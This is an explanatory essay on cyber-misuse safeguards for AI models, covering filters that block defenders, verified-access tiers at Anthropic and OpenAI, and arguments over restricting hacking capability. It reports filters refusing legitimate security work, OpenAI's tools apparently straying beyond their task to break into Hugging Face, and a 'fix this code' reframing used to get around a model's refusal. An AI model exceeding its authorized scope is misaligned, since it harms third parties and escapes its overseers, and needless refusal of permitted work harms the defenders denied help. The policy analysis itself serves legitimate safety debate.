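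When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was investigating a break-in, safeguards on the leading US models blocked its requests for help, so it used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Delay is especially harmful during a break-in because the intruder may still be inside. In one breach that Anthropic investigated, attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. At that pace, a defender who spends an hour looking for a model that will help loses about a third of the time available to stop the attack.

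Volunteer maintainers who hit a block probably have the fewest alternatives. Most lack the resources to search their own code for vulnerabilities, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis from the policy institute IAPS. A large company can buy another tool or hire a tester, but a volunteer may just move on to something else.

When Anthropic introduced real-time blocking in February 2026, it acknowledged that the approach would create friction for legitimate researchers and defenders, Fortune (2026) reported. Neither Anthropic nor the people who complained have quantified that friction in hours, money or unpatched flaws. The engineer's post drew more than 500 points on the forum Hacker News, so many programmers sympathized, but the score doesn't measure how many had lost work.

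Measuring how much the filter slows maintainers down wouldn't be very hard. A company could give two groups of maintainers the same list of flaws, turn the filter off for one group, and compare how many flaws each group fixed in a week.

### What attackers gain from AI

The harm that filters are meant to prevent is real. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the company detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude for espionage. According to IAPS, the group automated between 80 and 90 percent of the operation. That figure measures labor saved rather than extra damage, since a government can usually afford to hire people for the same work.

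A year later the method had spread well beyond governments. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including these four.

| Attackers | What they used AI for | Speed or scale |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking espionage operator | Phishing, sorting stolen data, rebuilding malware that security products had detected | More than 20 organizations targeted |
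| Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | Finding leaked credentials, exploring victims' systems, copying data | Some breaches completed within hours |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Searching security products for new flaws and writing exploits around the clock | About 50 organizations targeted |
| One French-speaking hacktivist | Writing attack tools and a search engine for stolen personal data | Access to at least 14 of 42 targets |

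Anthropic judges these gains by speed, scale and depth. The hacktivist is the clearest example, because a campaign against 42 targets would previously have taken a team. People still chose the targets and decided what to do with the stolen data.

The attackers used some exploits but mostly relied on familiar methods such as stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched equipment. Anthropic thinks the greater risk comes from AI speeding up every stage of an attack, and a filter that concentrates on exploit development covers only part of that risk. Building a search engine for personal records, for example, is ordinary software engineering, and only the origin of the records makes it criminal.

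Adrian Sanabria, who writes for security practitioners, argues in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) that opportunistic attackers don't need newly discovered flaws while flaws that are years old still work. If so, blocking vulnerability discovery would hardly affect them. But the argument doesn't cover every attacker, because the Chinese-speaking group did look for new flaws and found more than a dozen possible ones in network equipment in a single month.

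Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and it can only describe misuse it caught. The cases show what attackers can do with AI but not how often they do it.

### Whether blocking stops them

All the cyber operations in the September account used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which have narrower cyber filters than Fable. Those safeguards evidently didn't stop the attackers from reaching real victims. Anthropic banned accounts after identifying the operations, but some attackers were using access keys stolen from its customers. The hacktivist's campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys, so its traffic appeared to come from the keys' owners.

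Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. The stricter safeguards may have worked, but attackers may instead have preferred models with weaker safeguards, or Anthropic may have missed something. Fable 5 was also on sale for only about two of the nine months covered, so attackers had little time to use it.

Tests of the safeguards give somewhat better evidence. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques didn't work against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work at Anthropic and were testing a competitor's model, but CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, also found that the earlier GLM-5.2 would help with exploit development.

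Attackers' behavior suggests that restricted models are valuable to them. One Russian-speaking criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all without success, and attacked about thirty AI companies in four days in the process. The group probably wouldn't have gone to that much trouble if it thought a free, downloadable model would do the same job.

There is decent evidence that strict safeguards make a model harder to misuse, but whether they reduce the number of successful attacks depends on what attackers use instead.

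### What is left if attackers switch models

If an open-weight model can do the same job, blocking a closed model mainly delays the attacker for as long as it takes to switch. Blocking can still deny attackers whatever the best closed models can do that open-weight ones can't. Researchers usually express that difference as the number of months since the best closed model was as good as today's best open-weight one.

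In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months, based on scores on the Cyber-ECI, its index of hacking ability (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT‑5.4 from March (157) and GPT‑5.5 from April (162). By October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT‑6 Astra had reached 171. Some scores rest on only a few tests, so the estimate could easily be off by a month or two.

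The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a similar result with its own tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Its later *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap has broadly held since. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in November, matched Mythos 5 on three new cyber ranges about five months after Mythos 5 came out in June. The gap may be shorter across all subjects. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts it at 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

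Attackers' tools keep improving even if the gap stays stable. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), Epoch AI gave the open-weight model GLM 5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model turned them into working attacks on all six Firefox versions tested, at a cost of about $1,000 each once the setup was ready. No safeguards intervened, and a filter on Fable would have made no difference to these attacks.

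The same approach failed against Chrome, though the researchers spent about as much, roughly $100,000. Ament and colleagues warn that better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. Still, some targets seem too hard for GLM 5.3 but not for a better model, and a filter on the better model may keep some attackers out of those.

Some commentators, including Uren (2026) in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, think the remaining gap is too small to matter. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers faced serious obstacles to using AI agents until GLM-5.2 arrived and almost none afterward, while defenders still couldn't get Mythos.

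But attackers evidently don't always switch to open-weight models. Those in Anthropic's September cases kept using Claude, although they could have downloaded one. Some used stolen keys, which cost them nothing. Price can't explain the choice for the others, because AISI estimated that one run of its simulated corporate attack cost about $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. The attackers may also have found Claude more capable or easier to use.

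### Why a few months can matter

A delay of a few months is useful if defenders use it to fix flaws. In April, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. GLM-5.3 reached a broadly comparable level in August. On updated machines, its users couldn't exploit any flaw that defenders had fixed by then.

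Fixing a severe flaw that Mythos has found takes about two weeks on average, according to a security executive quoted by Mitchell, while Mythos Preview takes less than a day to build an exploit from a published flaw. Users then have to install the patch. IAPS cites a survey of 150 organizations that run industrial equipment, in which only 15 percent applied patches at least once a month and most sectors did so quarterly or less often. An organization that patches every quarter gets about two chances to install a fix in six months.

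The average time from the disclosure of a vulnerability to its confirmed exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours in April 2026, according to figures that IAPS reproduces. A defender who takes three months to fix a flaw after it becomes public is therefore far too late, and the safest time to fix it is before attackers can find it.

It is unclear how much the head start helped. More than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, saw "little public evidence that much has changed." He concluded that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been open-weight in April. A rush of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which people called "Black October." In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert mostly stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it.

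A month without disasters after GLM-5.3's release might mean that these models were less dangerous than people had feared, or that defenders had already fixed the flaws attackers would have used. The two explanations have opposite implications for blocking.

The head start only helps defenders who can use the better model. The engineer whose session was blocked could not, and finished the job with the same open-weight model that an attacker would have used. A filter that treats defenders and attackers alike delays both, so defenders lose much of their head start.

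### Where to set the threshold

These costs and benefits can go into one rule. Let q be the probability that a request is harmful, C the cost of blocking a legitimate request, H the damage an attacker would do with the model's help, and u the share of that damage that a block really prevents. Blocking is worthwhile on average when

$$q\,u\,H > (1-q)\,C, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad q > \frac{C}{C + uH}$$

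Suppose, with invented numbers, that blocking a legitimate request costs $20 of someone's time and blocking a harmful one prevents $10,000 of damage. The company should then block any request with more than a 0.2 percent chance of being harmful.

The filter in the earlier base-rate example caught 95 of 100 attacks in a million sessions and blocked 1 percent of legitimate sessions. At $20 per mistaken block, it wastes about $200,000 of users' time, or roughly $2,100 for each attack it blocks. If the company tightens the filter to catch 99 percent of attacks and false positives rise to 5 percent, the filter blocks four more attacks and about 40,000 more legitimate sessions, so each extra attack costs about $200,000 to block.

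The table shows when each step would be worth taking.

| Damage per attack (H) | Share a block prevents (u) | Damage prevented per block | Use the 95% filter? | Tighten it to 99%? |
|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| $100,000 | 1% | $1,000 | No | No |
| $100,000 | 50% | $50,000 | Yes | No |
| $1 million | 1% | $10,000 | Yes | No |
| $1 million | 50% | $500,000 | Yes | Yes |

The answer depends mostly on the damage prevented per block, which varies 500-fold in this table. A company could find out whether a mistaken block costs $10 or $50 by timing its users. Nobody knows the average damage from an AI-assisted attack that precisely, partly because a few disasters could account for most of it. If one attack in 1,000 does $1 billion of damage, that alone adds $1 million to the average.

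The share that a block prevents is just as uncertain, and it changes over time. It might be high for an exploit that only the newest closed model can write, and near zero for one that an open-weight model such as GLM 5.3 can write. As open-weight models gain an ability, the case for blocking it weakens, so a threshold that made sense in April may be much too strict by November.

Mistaken blocks could also change the result by leaving flaws unpatched, an effect no company has measured. Suppose one mistaken block in 10,000 leaves open a flaw that later causes $1 million of damage. That adds $100 to the average cost of a mistaken block, five times the value of the lost time. At $120 per mistaken block, the 95 percent filter no longer pays for itself in the third row, and tightening it no longer does in the fourth.

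### Filtered compared with what

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defended Fable's filter by arguing that critics should compare using Fable with continuing to use Opus, since Anthropic was never going to give everyone Mythos without safeguards. A user whom the filter sends to Opus in 5 percent of cases still gets the better model in the other 95 percent.

This seems true for most people. Lee's forensic tasks went to the model he would have used the week before. He had reason to be disappointed, but the release of Fable hadn't made those tasks any harder.

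The argument is weaker for someone who defends a system, because security also depends on what attackers have. A defender who stays on the same model while attackers move to a better one is worse off. The alternatives change too. In June the obvious substitute for Fable was Opus, but by November the engineer could choose GLM 5.3, which would do the whole job.

Mowshowitz's comparison shows that a filtered model is better than no new model, but this would be true even with a fairly bad filter, so the comparison also can't show that a filter has the right threshold. The improved filter on Fable 5.1 suggests that Anthropic might have reduced false positives in the first version by spending longer on the filter, though users would then have waited longer for the model.

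That trade-off became real on November 30, 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Poor filters now also affected people they would never have blocked, because nobody outside a restricted group could use the next model.

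Pausing a model's release can lose users much more time than a filter's false positives would. Suppose a new model would save a programmer one hour a week, and a filter would wrongly block 2 percent of the programmer's ten weekly sessions, wasting fifteen minutes each time. The false positives would waste three minutes a week on average, while a pause would lose the whole hour. For this programmer, Mowshowitz is clearly right that a flawed filter is better than no release.

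Anthropic also has to consider the attacks that the filter misses, which are more serious when the model is more capable. A pause prevents such misuse by the general public while it lasts, unless someone steals the model or gets in through a user with access. But it doesn't apply to the developers of open-weight models. If those models keep improving at their recent pace, a pause of several months could use up most of the lead that the best publicly available closed models have in cybersecurity.

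## Relaxing safeguards for verified users

When the text of a request can't show whether the sender is a defender or an attacker, a company can check details such as the sender's name, employer and past vulnerability reports. Verified access means relaxing the safeguards for people who pass such a check and keeping them for everyone else.

Relaxing safeguards for verified users can work because verification can bring the chance of harm below the threshold for blocking. With the invented figures used earlier, $20 lost per mistaken block and $10,000 of damage prevented per justified one, that threshold is 0.2 percent. If one in 100 requests for an exploit is harmful, the company should block them all. But suppose a check approves 95 percent of legitimate users and 5 percent of attackers. Only about one in 1,900 requests from approved users is then harmful (0.05 percent), so the company should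 allow those requests.

If blocking a harmful request prevents $100,000 of damage instead, the threshold falls to 0.02 percent. The company should then block even the approved users, unless it can vet them more strictly. This is a reason to have several levels of access and require more evidence for more dangerous work.

### Project Glasswing

At first, Anthropic itself chose who could use its strongest model. In April 2026, it gave roughly 50 organizations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more from over 15 countries. Most provide critical infrastructure, and many maintain software that other organizations depend on. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

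By October, Glasswing had helped uncover more than 100,000 vulnerabilities, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). The earlier count of more than 10,000 may not be comparable, because it included only flaws of high or critical severity.

Finding so many flaws improved security less than one might expect from the totals. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that the project hadn't yet reduced cyber risk enough. The slow part is now checking the findings, telling the maintainers and getting patches installed, so giving more people a tool for finding flaws may help little unless somebody has time to fix what they find.

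Choosing partners by hand is also too slow for the number of people who need access. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools, but by June Glasswing had reached about 200 organizations.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic also ran a program that security professionals could apply to join. It originally had one level of access and covered only Opus and Sonnet models. In October 2026, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three tiers, all of which include Mythos models.

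| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, writing detection rules, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorized penetration testing, red teaming, exploit development | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
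| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

For Defense Access, an individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Applicants describe their security work. Organizations also attest that their accounts use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and that they replace API keys, the codes that programs use to log in, at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, the second proof must be one that a fake login page can't capture, and Anthropic will no longer accept long-lived keys.

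Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets different evidence requirements for Red Team Access depending on the applicant. An in-house red team has to document its company's security program, name its leader and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also needs certified testers, public research or a redacted report of an earlier test. A penetration-testing firm can qualify with one strong credential, such as an accreditation or public credit for a recently reported vulnerability. A small firm without such a credential needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, public information about its services and proof of work in the past year.

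Red teams must also attest that they use company-controlled devices, restrict outgoing network traffic and run background checks. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government and asks what the applicant can't do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid isn't enough to qualify, because most grid operators need to defend the grid rather than attack it.

No tier removes all the limits. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also prohibits any request with stated malicious intent, though a careful attacker won't state it. The classifiers still block some permitted work by mistake, and Anthropic's filters for other subjects, such as biology, don't change.

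Everyone in the program must normally let Anthropic store their conversations to check for misuse. Organizations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep it for internal work. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes professionals as accepting closer monitoring in exchange for models without the filters, although some filters remain in practice.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

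OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced the company's own program in February as a pilot alongside GPT‑5.3‑Codex. By April, OpenAI was expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) also introduced GPT‑5.4‑Cyber, a version of GPT‑5.4 that refuses fewer security tasks and can help analyze compiled programs. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models do to checking who uses them.

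In August OpenAI divided the program into two tiers. Daybreak Blue relaxes the safeguards on general models for defensive work. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security, starting with GPT‑5.6‑Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how many advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or getting around a login, each model would carry out.

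| Model | Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|---:|
| GPT‑5.6 Sol | Standard | 1.5% |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT‑5.5‑Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT‑5.6‑Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference on this test because it removed the outside filter, but the model still refused. Verifying users therefore does little for such work unless the company also has a model that will do it. OpenAI chose unusually sensitive requests, so Blue probably helps much more with ordinary defensive tasks.

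GPT‑5.6‑Cyber also had extra training in finding flaws and developing exploits, but its benchmark results were mixed. It beat the general model, GPT‑5.6 Sol, on ExploitGym but did worse on ExploitBench's standard test and on another test that graded vulnerability reports. OpenAI thinks it sometimes wrote too little in those reports. In real use, GPT‑5.6‑Cyber found two previously unknown flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that an attacker could have combined.

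Its successor, GPT‑6 Cyber, is more tightly restricted. OpenAI released it in November to a small group of approved customers because it could greatly help attackers (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). In OpenAI's tests, the model wrote working exploits for 948 Linux vulnerabilities, compared with 166 for GPT‑5.6 Sol (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical*). OpenAI rates its hacking ability "Critical," a step above GPT‑5.6‑Cyber's "High." Organizations with Daybreak Red need separate approval to use it.

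OpenAI and Anthropic now treat individuals differently. In August OpenAI described both tiers as open to approved individuals, but its current rules limit Red to businesses, with some exceptions. Individuals can still apply for Blue, which keeps the standard safeguards on GPT‑6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest general model. Individuals with Anthropic's Defense Access get reduced safeguards on Mythos 5.2. On paper, an independent researcher can therefore do more with Anthropic's strongest model than with OpenAI's, but the actual difference depends on how the filters behave.

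### Getting results without directing the model

A company can also let customers benefit from a strong model without letting them instruct it, by running the model on a fixed task and giving them only the finished result. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behavior occurs when users have direct access, because a malicious user can try to steer the model.

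In Claude Security, for example, a customer on an Enterprise plan selects a code project, and Claude Mythos 5.2 searches it for flaws. The customer gets a description of each flaw, ratings of its severity and of the model's confidence, and a suggested fix that a person must approve. Mythos may work out how to exploit a flaw while searching, but the customer can't ask it for an exploit. Customers who want help applying the fix use whichever models they already have in Claude Code.

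This avoids much of the difficulty of judging requests, because Anthropic decides in advance what the product can return. But the product is less useful to someone who needs to ask follow-up questions or test an unusual theory about a flaw.

Constrained products can still help an attacker, since a list of flaws in someone else's program is valuable even without exploits. Claude Security is meant for code the customer owns, but anyone can copy an open-source project into their own account and scan it. They could then ask an open-weight model to write exploits for the reported flaws, much as Epoch AI did when it gave GLM 5.3 Mozilla's published fixes.

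Anthropic lets other companies build constrained products for defensive work if it approves each one and retains the data. It also approves managed services, in which a security firm's staff use Claude, review the results, and give clients only the finished work. It doesn't yet accept products that let customers prompt the model. OpenAI has a partner program that lets firms including Accenture and Cisco build its cyber models into products and services.

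### What verification misses

Verification provides evidence of who someone is and what they have done before, but not of why they are sending a particular request. OpenAI illustrates its access tiers with a prompt in which a user asks the model to test an exploit on a live website. The user gives no evidence of having permission to attack the site. GPT‑5.5 with ordinary verified access offered a safer alternative, while GPT‑5.5‑Cyber built a tool for the attack and tried it on a practice server.

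The companies rely heavily on promises for that. Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone authorizes each test in advance, but the teams give this assurance when they apply, before most of the tests exist. OpenAI's terms make an applicant's answers and attestations part of the contract, so a customer who lied would presumably breach it, but OpenAI might not find out until after an attack.

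A signed authorization for each target would be better evidence, but checking one for every test would take a lot of work, and an attacker could forge the authorization.

A model can also misbehave when its user is honest. In August OpenAI was still investigating how its own tools had broken into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI has since trained GPT‑6 Cyber to stay within the scope that researchers set. This should help if the model strays from its task, but not if the researcher deliberately names a target they have no right to attack.

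Relaxing safeguards also makes verified users' accounts more attractive to thieves. The hacktivist who spent a month using stolen Claude keys would have had more trouble if each key had expired within seven days, unless the thief could keep stealing new ones. Anthropic's stricter login rules address this risk. OpenAI announced in August that individual members would need hardware security keys from September. OpenAI also accepts requests for GPT‑6 Cyber only from approved network addresses.

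A dishonest employee can pass all these checks because the account really is theirs. Background checks may catch some dishonest employees, and a limit of 75 users gives a company fewer people to watch. But a red teamer who attacks a competitor may use the same tools and commands as in an authorized test. The most useful clue might be an unfamiliar target, which a monitor could detect only with a list of the red teamer's clients.

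Data retention lets the AI company investigate afterward, and knowing that someone may read the conversations could deter some insiders. But an honest penetration tester's conversations may describe flaws that a client hasn't fixed yet, and retaining those conversations creates another copy that someone could steal. The customer-cloud monitoring system that Kovacs describes could reduce that risk by leaving the data with the customer.

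The organizations exempt from retention are the hardest to monitor, and OpenAI warned in April that it might not offer permissive models to customers whose use it can't see. Neither company appears to have published how many verified accounts it has caught misusing its models. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether the share of attackers who get through is closer to 5 percent or 50 percent.

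### Who has trouble getting verified

Small security firms are at a disadvantage when applying for Red Team Access. A self-employed penetration tester can't apply as an individual. If they have a registered business but no strong credential, they would still need a second certified tester. They would also need separate approval to use Claude for client work, which is most of what a penetration tester does. A large company can assign someone to the paperwork, but a self-employed tester has to take time off from paid work to do it.

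Some defenders can't or won't get verified. Anthropic doesn't accept photocopies of an ID, and OpenAI requires individual applicants to be at least 18, which excludes younger students who compete in capture-the-flag events. A maintainer known online only by a pseudonym may not want to send in a passport. The engineer who switched to GLM 5.3 had an identity document but didn't want to hand it over for a one-line fix.

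Even a two-day review is too slow in an emergency like the three-hour cloud break-in that Anthropic investigated. A company can avoid the delay by getting verified in advance, but the companies that think to do this are probably better prepared for a break-in anyway.

The programs include measures meant to reduce these burdens. Anthropic lets individuals apply for Defense Access on an ordinary paid plan, and organizations waiting for a higher tier can use a lower one if they qualify for it. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Anthropic also scans open-source projects for free, which gives maintainers some of the benefit without Defense Access.

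A broader objection is that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out. OpenAI wrote in April that it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves," and promised clear, objective criteria. Yet it currently considers how much an applicant could strengthen the wider security ecosystem, which seems hard to judge objectively and likely to favor large companies. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

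Publishing approval rates by size of organization, and letting someone outside the company hear appeals, would make unfair decisions easier to find and correct.

### Sorting people by job

The tiers are based on security jobs, but many people who do some security work have another job. Anthropic tells customers they don't need verification for everyday secure development, such as reviewing code and patching known flaws. But its advice on who should get Defense Access includes "developers and other employees who do security or security-adjacent work."

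That could describe a large share of programmers. Someone who maintains a login system may spend most of the year adding features, then need to find out whether a reported flaw is real. If they apply for access only when they need it, they have to wait. If their company gives access to everyone who might need it, the group of approved users becomes much larger, and many of them will hardly ever use it. On Anthropic's Team plans, access automatically covers every user, so an accountant could have the same reduced safeguards as the security staff.

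In OpenAI's Codex app, reduced refusals are off by default, and an approved user switches them on for a particular request. A developer can therefore have access without using it for ordinary programming. Switching them on shows that the user thinks the task involves security, but not whether anyone has authorized the task.

Anthropic's sharpest boundary is between Defense Access and Red Team Access, roughly where the maintainer's work began to differ from the exploit developer's in the photo viewer example. Defense Access covers checking that a flaw is real, but exploit development requires the higher tier, Red Team Access. Anthropic therefore treats some of the work of programmers and defenders as too similar to separate, but assumes that exploit development can be left to specialists.

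That assumption will sometimes be wrong, because defenders may also have to write an exploit to learn how serious a flaw is, as with the FreeBSD flaw. A volunteer maintainer who wanted to do this would presumably need Red Team Access, which individuals can't apply for.

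## Whether it makes sense to restrict the capability itself

Verified access leaves a model's hacking ability in place and limits who can use it. A more drastic option is to keep the ability from nearly everyone, by changing the model or withholding it. The US government came close to this in June 2026, when its export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Many security researchers objected that restricting the ability to attack software inevitably hurts the people who repair it.

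### The argument that restriction can't work

Their objection amounts to a short argument:

1. Attacking software and repairing it use the same ability.
2. A restriction on an ability affects everything people use that ability for.
3. So a restriction strict enough to stop attacks will cripple engineering, and one mild enough to spare engineering won't stop attacks.

If this is right, the whole idea is incoherent, and a better filter or a better law won't help.

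Katie Moussouris, who created the first bug bounty programs at Microsoft and the Pentagon, comes closest to making the whole argument. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she describes the research paper behind the controls, which Anthropic had shown her privately. The researchers gave several Claude models open-source code with known flaws and new code with planted ones. Fable 5 refused to "review the code for security issues." The researchers then asked the models to "fix this code" and, in several manual steps, turned the output into scripts that test the patches.

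Such scripts can double as proofs of concept. Moussouris concludes that nobody can remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs and checking the fixes. The software developer Willison (2026) agrees, adding that security flaws are the most important bugs for a coding model to fix. CEPA, a policy institute, quotes the cybersecurity expert Anne Neuberger as saying that the first steps of exploiting a network and defending it look exactly the same.

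Moussouris's example is good evidence that repair overlaps with the early part of an attack, but weaker evidence that a restriction must fail. Although she wrote that the behavior "cannot meaningfully be fixed," Anthropic's July classifier nearly always blocks the technique. She was right about the drawback, though, because the classifier also blocks ordinary coding more often.

The first premise is also too strong. Claude Opus 4.6 was good at fixing vulnerabilities but almost never managed to exploit one, so the two abilities can't be identical. Neuberger's remark is only about the first steps. Whether it makes sense to restrict the capability depends largely on whether the later steps are different enough to restrict separately.

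### Blocking only the hardest steps

An attack usually fails if any one of its steps fails, so a restriction doesn't have to cover the steps that attackers share with engineers. In the photo viewer example, a company could let its model help find the faulty line but block it from helping use the crash to take control. The maintainer would lose very little, and the attacker could crash the viewer but not break in, unless they could do the blocked step themselves or with another model.

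Even Alex Stamos, a leading opponent of the June controls, seems to think a line can be drawn. Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, headed a group of security leaders who asked the government to lift the controls. According to SC Media, the group wrote in an open letter that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and argued that secure code review shouldn't count as an offensive capability. But in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos said that only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn proofs of concept into fully autonomous attack chains. He added that nobody could give Fable the entire Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and ask for all its security bugs.

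Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so if Stamos is right, the difference between them came from the safeguards. More than 100 security leaders still found Fable useful enough to campaign for its return. That counts against the third premise, because restricting the hardest work evidently didn't make the model useless for everything else.

Restricting the capability did have a downside, because Linux kernel maintainers would presumably love to give a model the whole kernel and get back a list of bugs.

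The argument is much stronger for flaws that take no extra skill to exploit. In the online shop example, the quality tester's test was the same as the thief's attack, so any restriction that stopped the thief would also have stopped the tester.

### Products that mostly help attackers

A company can also restrict what people make with a skill without restricting the skill itself. For example, ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. Writing it requires knowledge of files and encryption that programmers use all the time, but hardly any of them need finished ransomware.

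Anthropic uses this asymmetry to decide what to prohibit outright on Fable 5. Its list also includes wipers (programs that destroy data), hidden channels for controlling infected machines, and attacks on the systems that route internet traffic. A model that refuses to build any of these can still write backup software or encrypt a customer database.

Someone who accepts the argument could answer that refusing to write ransomware restricts a use rather than an ability. That is true, but it makes the argument much less important. It would then be an objection only to making models worse at hacking in general, as Anthropic tried to do when it trained Opus 4.7, and not to most of the safeguards companies use.

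The asymmetry is less clear for some products, such as tools for evading detection, and Anthropic says it may add items to the list or remove them. Vulnerability discovery is the hardest case because it seems to favor defenders. Anthropic cites the security community's long-held view that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers. A list of attackers' products therefore can't justify a general ban on looking for vulnerabilities.

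### What a request gives away

The second premise doesn't apply to a filter that screens requests, because people with the same skill can ask for very different things. Such a filter can block a script that encrypts someone else's files without making the model worse at converting a folder of images.

A filter gets most of its evidence from the user. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) makes this point about safety training, which teaches a model to consider how legitimate a request seems. The model has to infer the circumstances from the request, so an attacker can invent false ones or work up to the harmful part over several messages.

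Judging requests therefore works best when the harm is part of what the user asks for, as with a ransom note, and badly when the harm depends on facts outside the conversation. "Fix this code" is the same request whether the user maintains the program or plans to attack it, so distinguishing skills from requests doesn't help much with the case that led to the June controls.

### Rules that are sometimes wrong

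A restriction can have results between crippled engineering and unrestrained attacks, which the third premise seems to treat as the only two possibilities. It might, for example, stop a third of attacks and take up 1 percent of engineers' time. Speed limits also slow down some safe drivers and don't stop all the dangerous ones, but few people conclude that speed limits make no sense, and the usual argument is about where to set them.

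Some critics of AI restrictions argue mainly about whether the restrictions do more good than harm. CEPA argues that restrictions will at best delay determined hackers and at worst leave defenders at a disadvantage. But a delay gives defenders time to fix flaws.

In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe cites earlier security technologies that raised similar fears. The US government restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s. Later examples include Metasploit, a toolkit with ready-made exploits; fuzzing, which tests a program with huge numbers of unusual inputs; and Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hundreds of security tools. Saxe thinks that each time, the argument that the technology benefits defenders won because it was correct.

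This record is a good reason to distrust predictions of disaster, but the earlier tools needed someone who knew how to use them. Anthropic engineers with no security training got a working exploit from Mythos Preview overnight. Saxe also accepts that locking down a frontier model might make sense one day if the evidence supported it, so Saxe and the government disagree about the evidence rather than about whether restriction could ever make sense.

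Because attacking and repairing software take overlapping skills, restrictions hinder some legitimate work and still let some help through to attackers, especially with simple flaws and requests like "fix this code." Restrictions can still be worthwhile in principle, depending on how much they deny attackers given what else attackers could use.

### Measuring what a model adds

Uplift is what a model adds to the ability that a user already has from other tools. One simple way to measure it is

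$$U = p_{\text{model}} - p_{\text{other}}$$

where the first term is an attacker's chance of success with the model and the second is the chance with the best tools available without it.

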